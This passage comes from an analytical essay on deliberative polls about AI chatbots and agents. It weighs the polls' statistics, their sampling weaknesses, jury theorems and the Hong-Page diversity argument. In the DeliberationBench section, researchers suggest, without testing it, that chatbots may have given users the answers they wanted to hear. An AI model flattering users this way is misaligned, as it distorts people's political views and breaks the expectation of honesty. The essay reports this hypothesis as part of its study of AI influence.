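Analysts subtract the control group's average change from the participants' average change to remove changes that would have happened without the forum, including any that come from filling in a long questionnaire. The result is called the difference in differences.

One German result shows why that matters. Participants' average support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user fell from 2.76 to 2.07, a drop of 0.69. On its own this drop is statistically significant at the 0.001 level, meaning that chance would produce one so large less than once in a thousand times if opinions had not really moved. But support among the controls also fell, from 3.53 to 3.02. The calculation is:

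(2.07 − 2.76) − (3.02 − 3.53) = −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19

German participants became more hostile to undisclosed humanlike chatbots, but most of that change also occurred among Germans who did not attend. The remaining 0.19 is not significant. The decimals differ slightly because of rounding.

Comparing participants with controls can also produce a significant effect when participants hardly changed their views. Germans rated whether people should be allowed to use a chatbot for help with a relationship without the other person knowing. Participants' support fell by 0.12, which is not significant, while controls' support fell by 0.57. The difference in differences is a significant +0.45, but it arose because support fell more among controls. Attributing it to deliberation requires assuming that participants would otherwise have followed the controls.

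The largest German effect was a 1.01-point increase, relative to the control group, in support for chatbots that get their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. About half of this effect also came from the control group, where support fell by 0.53 points.

Chang and colleagues calculated a difference in differences for 36 items in each country, which makes 144 comparisons. The table shows how many were significant at the 5 per cent level, and how many of those were also significant at the 1 per cent level. The last row shows how many items already differed significantly between participants and controls before the event.

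| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Significant effects, out of 36 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 30 |
| Of these, significant at 1 per cent | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Items with a significant difference at the start | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 19 |

If deliberation had no effect, about 7 of the 144 comparisons would still be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, and one or two at the 1 per cent level. The actual counts were 30 and ten. It is therefore very unlikely that all the effects are flukes, though several of the 30 may well be, and the count does not show which. Because the items overlap in subject and the same people answered all of them, chance results would tend to cluster, so the gap between 7 and 30 is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be for 144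 unrelated tests.

The other 114 comparisons show no reliable effect, but opinions on those items may still have changed. In the American sample, effects just above half a point on the ten-point scale reached significance and an effect of 0.44 did not, so the forum could have moved Americans by a third of a point on many items without the analysis detecting it. An average can also stay the same while individuals change their opinions in opposite directions. Stanford's researchers add that an opinion that survives the opposing arguments is also worth knowing about.

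### Where the countries agreed and where they diverged

The clearest result shared by all four countries was a fall in support for chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. Average support fell by 1.06 points in Brazil, 0.91 in Germany, 0.70 in Spain and 0.97 in the United States. After subtracting the change in each country's control group, the effects are −1.15, −0.46, −0.49 and −0.60 respectively, and all but the German one are significant. The raw drops in Brazil and Germany were almost the same size, but the German control group also became less favourable over those weeks, while the Brazilian one did not.

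Participants in all four countries also became more favourable to using past conversations if users are informed and can delete them. The effects were 0.57 in Brazil, 0.33 in Germany, 0.99 in Spain and 0.51 in the United States, and again only Germany's was not statistically significant. Because opinion shifted in the same direction in all four samples on both of these closely related proposals, chance is a much less plausible explanation here than for an item where opinion shifted in only one country.

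On other items, opinion in the countries moved in opposite directions. One proposal said chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organisations even when these conflict with local or national views. Deliberation lowered Brazilian support by 0.55 points and raised Spanish support by 0.49, and both changes were significant. The share in favour fell from 70.0 to 62.4 per cent in Brazil and rose from 47.1 to 55.1 per cent in Spain, which brought the two countries closer together.

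Groups within a country did not always converge. Chang and colleagues report that views generally moved closer together between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't. But in Brazil, support for humanlike chatbots rose from 59.9 to 62.7 per cent among men and fell from 52.7 to 48.8 per cent among women, widening the gap from 7 points to 14. In the United States, people under 45 began 20 to 40 points more favourable than older people to several proposals on romance and relationships, and much of that gap remained at the end.

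Some of the largest shifts occurred in very small groups. Support for undisclosed use of past conversations fell by about 30 points among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, but they made up 15.5 per cent of the Brazilian sample, or roughly 52 people. The German sample had fewer than 30 people in that age group.

### Three weaknesses in the comparison

YouGov assigned people to the forum or the control group before anyone decided whether to attend. Comparing everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other would have had much of the strength of an experiment. The published results instead compare the 39 per cent of those invited to the forum who spent a weekend discussing chatbots with the 74 per cent of controls who answered a questionnaire.

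People willing to spend a weekend deliberating may be more curious about AI, and their opinions might have shifted more that autumn even if they hadn't taken part. Difference in differences removes a fixed gap between the groups but not a tendency to change at different rates.

The usual way to correct for non-attendance is to send the second questionnaire to everyone invited, including those who did not attend, and compare them all with the controls. YouGov sent it only to those who attended. Including absentees would, however, dilute any effect of the forum. If it moved attendees by 0.6 points and absentees not at all, the average change for everyone invited would be only about 0.23 points, which is hard to detect without a much larger sample.

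Self-selection also limits how far the forum's results apply to the public. Chang and colleagues call the samples highly representative and the results generalisable, and they use the similarity of participants and controls at the start as a check. But both groups had told YouGov they were interested, so they could resemble each other without resembling the nearly 10,900 people who said no. If YouGov asked those people the same questions in its first interview, comparing their answers with the volunteers' would be a better test.

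Another problem with the German results is that participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 items before the forum began, when chance would produce about two. Five of Germany's eight significant effects are on those items, and in all five the two groups ended closer together than they started. For example, on letting informed users do as they like with chatbots, participants began 1.06 points below the controls and finished 0.45 below.

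That is roughly what would happen if part of the initial gap was accidental. People's ratings vary a little from one questionnaire to the next, so a group that happens to score unusually low the first time will tend to score nearer the average the second time, an effect called regression to the mean. This cannot explain the Brazilian result on past conversations, where participants started 0.67 points below the controls and ended 1.83 below.

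The significance tests were t-tests, which assume that participants' answers are independent of one another. But participants talked in small groups, and Gelauff and colleagues give 8 to 15 people as the ideal group size on Stanford's platform. If one persuasive person or striking story moves a whole group of nine, their changed answers should not be counted as nine independent pieces of evidence.

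Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' answers to 1 for identical. Suppose the groups had nine members and ρ was 0.1. For the American sample:

393 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.1) = 393 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 218

If ρ is 0.1, the 393 Americans would provide about as much information as 218 people who had never met. That value is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The figure would be 339 with a ρ of 0.02, and 187 with a ρ of 0.1 and groups of twelve.

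The difference in differences loses less precision, because the controls did not talk to one another and only the participants' data are affected. Assuming groups of nine and a ρ of 0.1, an American result exactly at the 5 per cent significance level would move to about 9 per cent. The ten results that were significant at the 1 per cent level would still be significant at 5 per cent, but many of the weaker ones would not. Those ten are therefore the safer choices for anyone relying on a single finding from the 2023 forum. They include the fall in support for undisclosed use of past conversations in Brazil and the United States, and the rise in Spanish support for openly using conversations that people can delete.

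### The forum of October 2024

A year later Meta and Stanford held another forum, on AI agents, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta reports 887 participants, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* of April 2025 reports a control group of 1,033. The forum averaged 177 participants per country, less than half the 2023 average, so an effect within one country had to be larger to be detectable.

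Participants considered nineteen proposals. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that they preferred agents that let people actively choose what the agent remembers over agents that remember by default or ask only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell users when they were picking up on emotional cues. The lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that participants favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotion, and preferred agents tailored to a culture or region over standardised ones.

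In the 2023 forum, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose in all four countries, though by only 0.1 points in Brazil. In 2024, approval of a similar statement about AI fell. The countries were different and the technology had moved from chatbots to agents, so it is impossible to say which of these changes mattered. But learning about AI evidently does not always shift opinion the same way on whether it relieves loneliness.

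### Polls in late 2025

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on proposals taken from Colorado's AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Participants discussed the use of these algorithms in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use them. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, with separate groups of 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado.

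The Colorado groups are very small for this kind of comparison. If people's changes on a ten-point scale varied about as much as the 2023 results suggest, the poll could detect an effect of roughly 0.55 points in the national groups, but an effect in the Colorado groups would have to be about 1.1 points. Only one of the 144 effects in Meta's 2023 forum was that large. The poll would therefore probably miss a change of ordinary size in Coloradans' views on their own state's law.

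The Industry-Wide Forum, held in November 2025, had 503 participants in the United States and India. Participants supported AI agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were more open to risky uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it completes an action. They also liked agents that adapt to a user's culture, but Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they wanted the agent to ask about the user's norms instead of guessing them from location or language.

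Both summaries describe what participants favoured but not how far their opinions had moved. Most participants may have already preferred approval before payment when they arrived, so these findings are much stronger evidence of what participants thought at the end than of what deliberation did. The lab has announced another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026 with more companies, but its list of deliberations on AI included no results from that forum as of May 2026.

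Meta and the lab published more detailed figures from another forum, in November 2025, on AI glasses and other wearable devices. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports 300 participants in the United States and 250 in India, while the lab's US report (2026) counts 319 Americans. Participants read the usual briefing and could also question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, and 56.5 per cent of the Americans used it.

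American participants became much more opposed to glasses that constantly process the wearer's surroundings and automatically select what to record. Opposition rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent, and the average rating fell by 0.76 points. Support for letting wearers control all processing and recording rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent. The largest shift in average rating, 1.30 points, was towards letting workplaces and schools set their own rules about glasses, and support for this rose from 62.7 to 80.4 per cent. These figures do not subtract changes in the control group, so some of the shifts may shrink when that is done, as the German result on humanlike chatbots did.

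Participants also formed opinions on whether governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public. Support for this rose from 31.6 to 38.9 per cent, but "don't know" answers fell by almost the same amount, from 10.6 to 3.2 per cent, and the average rating did not change significantly.

The US report also covers a scenario set ten years in the future, when AI glasses are common. The change in time frame made little difference to the most and least popular options. For glasses that choose what to record but ask permission first, support after deliberation rose from 41.3 to 46.0 per cent in the present scenario and fell from 46.9 to 40.5 per cent in the future one. Neither change in the average rating was significant, and the percentages could be cited selectively to claim that deliberation either increases or reduces support for such glasses.

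Stanford's researchers asked participants in several forums whether AI has a positive impact on their lives. The share who said yes rose after deliberation in all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. These increases are not adjusted for changes in the control groups.

The share of participants who viewed AI positively was less stable across forums than the direction in which deliberation moved it. In 2023, 49.8 per cent of American participants thought AI had a positive impact before they deliberated. In the wearables forum two years later, the American share rose from 38.2 per cent to 47.2 per cent, so this group was less positive after deliberating than the first had been before. Differences between the two samples could account for some of the gap. If American opinion did become more negative in those two years, a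 company still relying on the 2023 forum's final answers would be using the considered views of a public whose opinions had since changed.

### A Norwegian experiment on public services

Norwegian researchers working with Stanford had already tried the method on AI in June and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* that 118 participants considered whether the authorities should use AI in deciding where to settle refugees, whom to release on parole, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. The control group had 89 people.

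Participants' support rose for all three uses. On a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), their average rating for parole rose from 3.58 to 4.49, crossing the neutral point of 4. The average rose from 4.28 to 5.22 for refugee settlement and from 4.32 to 5.17 for sick-leave meetings. The controls' averages changed by less than 0.1.

The article's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports differences in differences of 0.85 for sick leave and 0.94 and 1.00 for the other two uses. Its regression table lists 1.00 under refugees, but the starting values in that column match the ratings for parole, so the column headings were probably swapped. If so, deliberation raised support most for parole, the use that people had liked least.

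These effects are larger than those in Meta's 2023 forum. The smallest is 14 per cent of the length of its scale, while Meta's largest, on Brazilian support for undisclosed use of past conversations, is 11 per cent. This may be partly because the Norwegians concentrated on three specific decisions, whereas Meta's participants got through 38 proposals in a weekend, and partly because fewer people had firm opinions about AI in 2022. The Norwegian participants also rated their own knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher afterwards on a five-point scale, while the controls' ratings barely changed. Self-rated knowledge is a weaker measure than the factual questions Meta's participants answered.

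The researchers' model treats each person's two answers as if they came from two different people. This tends to overstate the uncertainty, because someone who starts out favourable usually stays fairly favourable. The model also ignores the fact that participants shared discussion groups, which tends to understate the uncertainty. All three effects are about three times their standard errors or more, so they would still be statistically significant if the uncertainty were somewhat larger than reported.

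The sample is a more serious concern. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population, which is a better start than an opt-in panel, but fewer than 1 per cent of them took part. The researchers had official data on everyone they drew, so they could compare the participants with the full sample. The two groups were similar in gender and income, but 61 per cent of participants had a higher education, against about 37 per cent of the full sample, and 81 per cent had voted in the last national election, against 69 per cent.

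Reweighting the results barely changed them, but the weights correct only for age, gender and county. Graduates and voters are still overrepresented in the weighted results. If graduates come to support government algorithms more readily than other people do, the true effect on the Norwegian public would be smaller than the measured effect.

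## Whether deliberation brings people closer to a correct moral answer

Someone who thinks that opinion change in a minipublic shows better moral judgment can argue as follows:

1. Some answers about how AI should behave are better than others by a procedure-independent standard.
2. Deliberation supplies facts, arguments and perspectives that bear on which answers are better.
3. Participants change their answers in response to them.
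4. So their later answers are likelier to be right than their earlier ones.

Researchers have studied empirically whether participants respond to reasons or to social pressure. But even if participants respond to reasons, deliberation won't necessarily bring them closer to a correct moral answer. People can respond sensibly to a one-sided set of facts and end up further from the truth. The argument also requires that moral questions have correct answers.

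### What "better" could mean

A moral realist thinks that moral facts hold whatever anyone believes or would agree to. When Ruth decides that an AI agent needs to ask only before spending above a limit, her new answer is better if it is closer to those facts, however few people share it. This is the strongest form of the judgment reading and the hardest to check, because nobody can look up the moral facts. In Meta's 2023 forum, for example, deliberation made Brazilians less favourable, and Spaniards more favourable, to chatbots that draw on international organisations' perspectives even when these conflict with local ones. If that proposal is right everywhere or wrong everywhere, one of the two groups moved away from the truth. A realist could reply that the right answer depends on how trustworthy each country's own institutions are, or that the best level of support may lie between the two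 starting points, since the groups ended up closer together. The polling data don't support one reply over the other.

A constructivist thinks that moral truths are whatever people would accept after reasoning under suitable conditions. If the right rule for AI agents is whatever rule an informed public would accept after a fair discussion, then Fishkin's inference about what the public would conclude is also an inference about what is right. But a constructivist has to specify the conditions, and one who requires terms that nobody could reasonably reject would be unlikely to accept a 60 per cent majority after a weekend. The standard also can't be the weekend's own result, because a group whose decision defines the right answer can't be wrong and so can't become more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry on the mathematics of group reliability,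 accepts socially constructed moral facts as a standard only if society constructed them before the group decided.

An expressivist thinks that when Ruth calls a spending limit acceptable, she is expressing an attitude rather than describing a fact. Many expressivists still think we can call some attitudes better than others, and that when we do, we express approval of how someone came to hold them, for instance by learning what confirmation screens are like for a person with a tremor. An expressivist can therefore say that Ruth's judgment has improved, but that is a moral position, and someone who thinks the tremor matters little could reject it without making any factual mistake.

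According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trouble in politics is often that the question is ambiguous, rather than that a fact is missing. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and these questions have different correct answers. The proposals in the AI forums are ambiguous in the same way. A participant who rates "AI chatbots should use the user's past conversations" might be reporting what she wants from her own chatbot, or what she thinks is acceptable for companies to do to any user.

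If participants report only what suits themselves, a majority can still identify the rule that serves most users, as long as people know their own interests. Opinion change would then show that participants had become better judges of what is good for them, but not that their moral judgment had improved.

### What survives without a single right answer

Even if there is no single correct answer about AI romance or spending limits, some answers can be worse than others because they rest on false beliefs, ignore relevant information or conflict with the same person's other answers. Realists and expressivists can both accept these standards, and analysts can measure whether answers meet them.

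The evidence that participants became better informed is mildly encouraging. Those in the 2023 forum answered more factual questions correctly afterwards, though many still got them wrong. The published percentages allow only a rough test of whether participants' views were consistent. The German percentages on chatbot romance imply that at least 15 per cent of participants supported both training chatbots to avoid it and letting informed users do as they like. The table gives the corresponding minimum for each country before and after the weekend.

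| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 10% | 16% |
| Germany | 3% | 15% |
| Spain | 0% | 14% |
| United States | 5% | 9% |

The minimum possible share of participants who supported both proposals rose in every country, so these figures aren't evidence that deliberation made opinions more coherent. They don't prove that participants became less consistent either, because the actual share could have started well above the minimum and then fallen, and supporting both proposals isn't necessarily a contradiction. To find out whether consistency changed, analysts would have to compare each person's pair of answers before and after deliberation.

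Even a clear gain on all these measures would not show that participants' moral judgment had improved, since someone who cares only about her own money can be well informed and perfectly consistent. The measures can still rule out some bad answers, which may be enough to make them useful to a company choosing between rules.

### What deliberation supplies

Deliberation may supply relevant considerations that participants would otherwise miss. Suppose one member of Ruth's group knows how banks refund mistaken purchases and another knows what it is like to use a phone with a tremor. Once they talk, everyone in the group can draw on both kinds of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy models deliberation as this kind of sharing. In the model, people gain little from talking if they start with the same information and habits of thought, and more if their sources differ. This is a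 reason to choose participants by lot and to mix them at the tables.

Much of what participants learn, however, comes from the organisers rather than from each other. An advisory board can check whether the statements in a briefing are true, but deciding which facts are relevant is partly a moral judgment. For example, a briefing on AI companions might describe lonely adults who benefit from them and omit teenagers. Every sentence could be accurate, and participants who reasoned carefully from it might still become more favourable to romantic chatbots than they should be. Adding a section on teenagers would help only if somebody had already judged that their interests are relevant.

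Balancing the sides doesn't remove the problem. If an advisory board gives two positions equal space, it treats them as equally worth considering, which is wrong if one of them is indefensible. The board must also decide which positions count as sides. It may make these choices well, but it makes them before deliberation begins, and the participants' final answers can't independently confirm them.

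### From individual answers to a reliable majority

The jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785 concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. There are n voters, where n is an odd number. Each has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. The chance that the majority is right is:

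P = Σ [n! ÷ (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and the fraction in square brackets is the number of ways to choose those k voters. With eleven voters, a correct majority has at least six members, so k runs from 6 to 11. If p is 0.6, the chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6^6 × 0.4^5, or about 0.22. Adding the chances for seven through eleven brings the total to 0.75.

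| Each voter's chance of being right | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 37% | 16% |
| 0.55 | 63% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% |

Larger groups magnify their members' tendency to be right or wrong. If each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority in a group of eleven is more reliable than a single voter, and the majority in a group of 101 is more reliable still. If the chance is 0.45, the majority is less reliable than a single voter, and adding people makes it worse. The theorem also requires a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, describe an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption of such results. If no answer about AI romance is correct, the theorem does not apply, because voters cannot have a 0.6 chance of choosing the correct one.

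Condorcet's jury theorem offers limited support for the view that opinion change reflects better moral judgment, because it does not show whether deliberation raises p, the probability that each person judges correctly. If people started at 0.55 and judged independently, an ordinary survey of 1,001 of them would have a correct majority more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so deliberation could add little accuracy. If deliberation reverses a majority, anyone who defends the result as better judgment has to assume that people were worse than chance at the start, or that their errors were correlated, and that deliberation corrected this. Norwegian participants moved from mild opposition to mild support for AI in parole decisions. One could use Condorcet's formula to defend either position, depending on whether one assumes they were competent before or after deliberating.

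Having only two options is less of a limitation, because Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the result to several options in 2001, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Each voter must then be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, but the chance of picking it can be below one half. For example, if voters were choosing among three options for how often a chatbot should remind people that it is a bot, a 40 per cent chance of picking the right one and a 30 per cent chance of picking each wrong one would be enough. The voters would still have to be independent.

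### How discussion can help individuals and hurt the majority

Answering privately doesn't make participants' errors independent, because participants may have read the same briefing and listened to the same experts. If the briefing misled one of them, it probably misled others as well.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the briefing and the experts point participants in the right direction, so that each has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly. There is a 20 per cent chance that they point in the wrong direction, which lowers each participant's chance to 0.4. Within either case, the participants' errors are independent. The majority's overall reliability is then:

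- 11 participants: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65
- 101 participants: 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.79

The figure never rises above 0.8, even with a million participants. This is an instance of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, in which larger groups are more reliable, but only up to a ceiling set by the shared evidence. A company that doubled the size of its forum would get a more precise estimate of what people think after reading its briefing, but no more protection against a bad briefing.

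Discussion can add another common cause, the influence of particular people. Suppose eleven participants judge independently and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. Their majority is then right 75 per cent of the time. If discussion raises each person's chance to 0.7 and they remain independent, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. But suppose each of the other ten has a 50 per cent chance of copying the most confident member, and otherwise judges independently. Each still has a 0.7 chance of being right, because the person they copy is as accurate as they are, but their majority is now right only about 73 per cent of the time, slightly less often than before the discussion. If they always copy, the figure falls to 70 per cent.

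In this example, every participant's judgment improved, but the majority became a less reliable guide to the right answer. The rise from 0.6 to 0.7 supports the claim that deliberation improved people's moral judgment, and the copying doesn't refute it. The loss of independence still matters a great deal to a company that treats the final majority as evidence of what is right.

Deliberative polls have some protection against confident participants swaying their groups, because a forum of 400 people might be split among 40 tables. If each table follows a different confident person, the tables' errors will partly cancel out when analysts combine the answers. Errors in the briefing won't cancel out, because every table read it. This is a reason to worry more about a poll's briefing materials than about its most confident participants.

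The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that deliberation usually improves judgment by broadening what people base it on. It also lists ways discussion can make judgment worse, such as spreading misleading evidence, setting off cascades of opinion and giving influence to bad opinion leaders. Whether later answers are more likely to be right therefore depends on how often discussion has each effect in the kind of event that produced them, which the mathematics can't establish.

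### Landemore's argument from diversity

An argument by the political theorist Hélène Landemore would give an AI company a reason to consult several hundred members of the public rather than a few moral philosophers, even if correctness were all that mattered. She claims that inclusive deliberation followed by majority rule is likely to find better answers than rule by a select few because it brings more cognitive diversity to a problem. By this she means that people interpret the world and make predictions using different models of how it works. She argues that because nobody can know in advance which issues a society will face or which experts it will need, it is safer to include everyone or, where that isn't feasible, representatives. She takes the argument to favour replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

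Landemore's claim that diversity matters more than individual competence relies mainly on a theorem from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, problem solvers look for the best of a fixed set of solutions. Each solver can improve some solutions but gets stuck at others. Solvers work together by taking turns improving the current solution until no one can improve it further.

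A simplified version of an example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how this works. There are four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ann can turn a into b and c into d, but cannot improve b. Ben can turn b into c, but cannot improve a or c. Across the four starting points, Ann reaches an average value of 0.75 and Ben about 0.69, so Ann is the better problem solver. Starting from a, Ann alone stops at b, and so would ten people who think exactly as she does. Ann and Ben together go from a to b, then to c, then to d.

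Hong and Page prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals drawn from a much larger pool. In their simulation, ten random agents also did better together than the ten best. Intuitively, the best performers tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that a diverse group sets off in more directions, and that this difference between random and expert groups depends on the problem being rugged enough, with many places to get stuck.

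Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the extra assumption that no two solutions are equally good. With that added, the assumptions already guarantee that all the solvers together always find the best solution, that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't, and that many copies of the best solver do no better than one.

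Thompson illustrates the theorem with a die, each throw of which selects one of six solvers. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group with every kind of solver, while the fifty best from 10,000 throws are almost certainly all copies of the same one. The first group outperforms the second, but this doesn't help anyone choose between real people, who don't come in identical copies. Ten human painters would divide up a house rather than all paint the same wall, as ten copies of an algorithm might.

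Thompson also reran the simulation. Each of the 6,840 possible agents searched for the highest of 2,000 values using its own list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. Ten random agents again beat the ten best. But when Thompson built groups whose agents differed as much as possible, every such group did worse than the median of 200 random groups. If diversity had explained the random agents' success, the most diverse groups should have done best. Thompson concludes that the experiment illustrates the benefits of randomness.

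Philosophers and social scientists still disagree about how much this matters. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds considerable value in her point about randomisation. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. Romaniega argues that the more able group wins under more realistic assumptions, and points out that the original assumptions imply that a group's discussion always ends in unanimity. None of the proposals in Meta's forums came close to unanimity.

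A more basic obstacle for moral questions about AI is that the model requires every solver to rank the solutions in the same way, and people who disagree about values don't. When Ben turns b into c, Ann has to be able to see that c is better. In the earlier example, a company was choosing between an agent that always asks before paying, one that acts freely and one that asks above a limit. Someone who puts convenience first would see changing "always ask" to "act freely" as an improvement, but someone who puts control first would see changing it back as an improvement, so the two could keep reversing each other's changes forever.

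The theorem therefore best supports the judgment reading where people already agree on what they want from a rule and are looking for a way to get it. It can't show that a diverse group will correct its members' values. Landemore's broader point about including people who think differently may still be right, because someone with a tremor can notice a drawback that everyone else in the group has overlooked. That claim about where relevant considerations come from is plausible without the theorem, but it is much weaker than the claim that diversity matters more than ability.

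### Judging chatbots by deliberative polls

Some researchers now use opinion change in deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines whether chatbots influence people's political views in a good way. It tests whether a conversation with a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll on the same question, rather than deciding which views people ought to end up with.

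The comparison used 65 proposals from four Stanford polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered 12 topics. Six of these came from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and the rest concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six language models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, while a control group talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

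The conversations were short, averaging ten minutes and 6.6 messages from the participant, but about 44 per cent of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. The average change on each proposal tended to go in the same direction as in the polls, and this association was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no significant association in the control group, but that group was only a third as large as the one that discussed the topics, so a weak association would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less compelling than most of the others.

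The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and grew by a negligible 0.03 in the chatbot conversations. The spread of individual opinions also narrowed in the polls. It widened slightly after the conversations, but not significantly differently from the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the chatbots may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, which a participant with opposing politics is less likely to do.

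The DeliberationBench paper interprets its main result as a sign that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects". That conclusion depends on several premises, including that the opinion changes in the polls were themselves desirable. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt openly ask readers to assume that these changes come mainly from good influences, such as new information and reflection. This assumption is close to the view that deliberation improves moral judgment, so DeliberationBench can't also serve as evidence for that view. If the polls had moved people in the wrong direction, a model that did the same would still score well.

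Hewitt and colleagues also offer a more cautious, procedural defence. They argue that people who disagree about taxes or chatbots can still agree that deliberative polling is a legitimate way to change minds. This defence may justify using the polls as a standard, but it doesn't justify calling their results epistemically desirable, because a legitimate process can lead people to a mistaken view.

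The argument also assumes that similar changes in opinion come from similar influences. The similarity is some reason to doubt that the polls' results depend entirely on pressure from other participants, since the chatbot users faced none. But Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for instance by giving faulty or one-sided arguments. The similarity may also have a common cause, since the experts who write briefing materials and the models that answer questions may draw on much the same published opinion. If that opinion is slanted, both will tend to push people the same way, and their agreement will be easy to mistake for confirmation.

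The benchmark also needs the polls' results to be stable, so that another random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. This is uncertain for the American part of Meta's forum, where only four of 36 effects were statistically significant after subtracting the control group's change. Random error of this kind normally weakens a correlation rather than creating one, so it doesn't explain the overall result. But it makes comparisons on single proposals unreliable, and those are the comparisons a developer would most want when checking whether its model is misleading people.

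Kroner Dale and colleagues would treat a zero or negative correlation with the polls as a cause for concern, but they don't think developers should train models to match the polls perfectly. They would use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model gives people true information and represents different viewpoints fairly. Hewitt and colleagues add that a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll would, for example with information that sways them the opposite way, and that it would be wrong to penalise the model for this. But to recognise such a case, someone has to judge the information and arguments on their merits, without using the poll as the standard, and they could scrutinise the poll in the same way.

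## What causes participants to change their minds

Much of the case for minipublics assumes that participants change their minds for good reasons, and so does DeliberationBench. In *Change for the Better*, Neblo calls this a "buried premise". Even if deliberation is attractive in theory and changes opinions in practice, the changes may not be for the better. If people change their minds for morally irrelevant reasons, deliberation wastes time and money, and if they give in to power or pressure to conform, it makes existing inequalities worse.

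The table lists six possible causes. Accommodation here means going along with what others want without being persuaded it is right, as people do in a settlement.

| Cause | Pattern to expect | How to classify the change |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the questionnaire twice | The control group changes too | Usually none of the three, though a second answer may be more careful |
| Briefing materials | Opinion moves before any discussion, and in the same direction at every table | Moral learning if the materials are accurate and fair, distortion if they are slanted |
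| Private reflection | Opinion moves without conversation | Learning, at least by the participant's own standards |
| Arguments heard in discussion | Tables that hear a better case for a proposal move further towards it | Learning if the arguments are sound |
| Social pressure | People at the same table converge, whatever the arguments | Distortion, or accommodation if they knowingly go along with the group |
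| Influence of advantaged members | Opinion moves towards what men, graduates or richer people thought at the start | Distortion, unless those people know something relevant |

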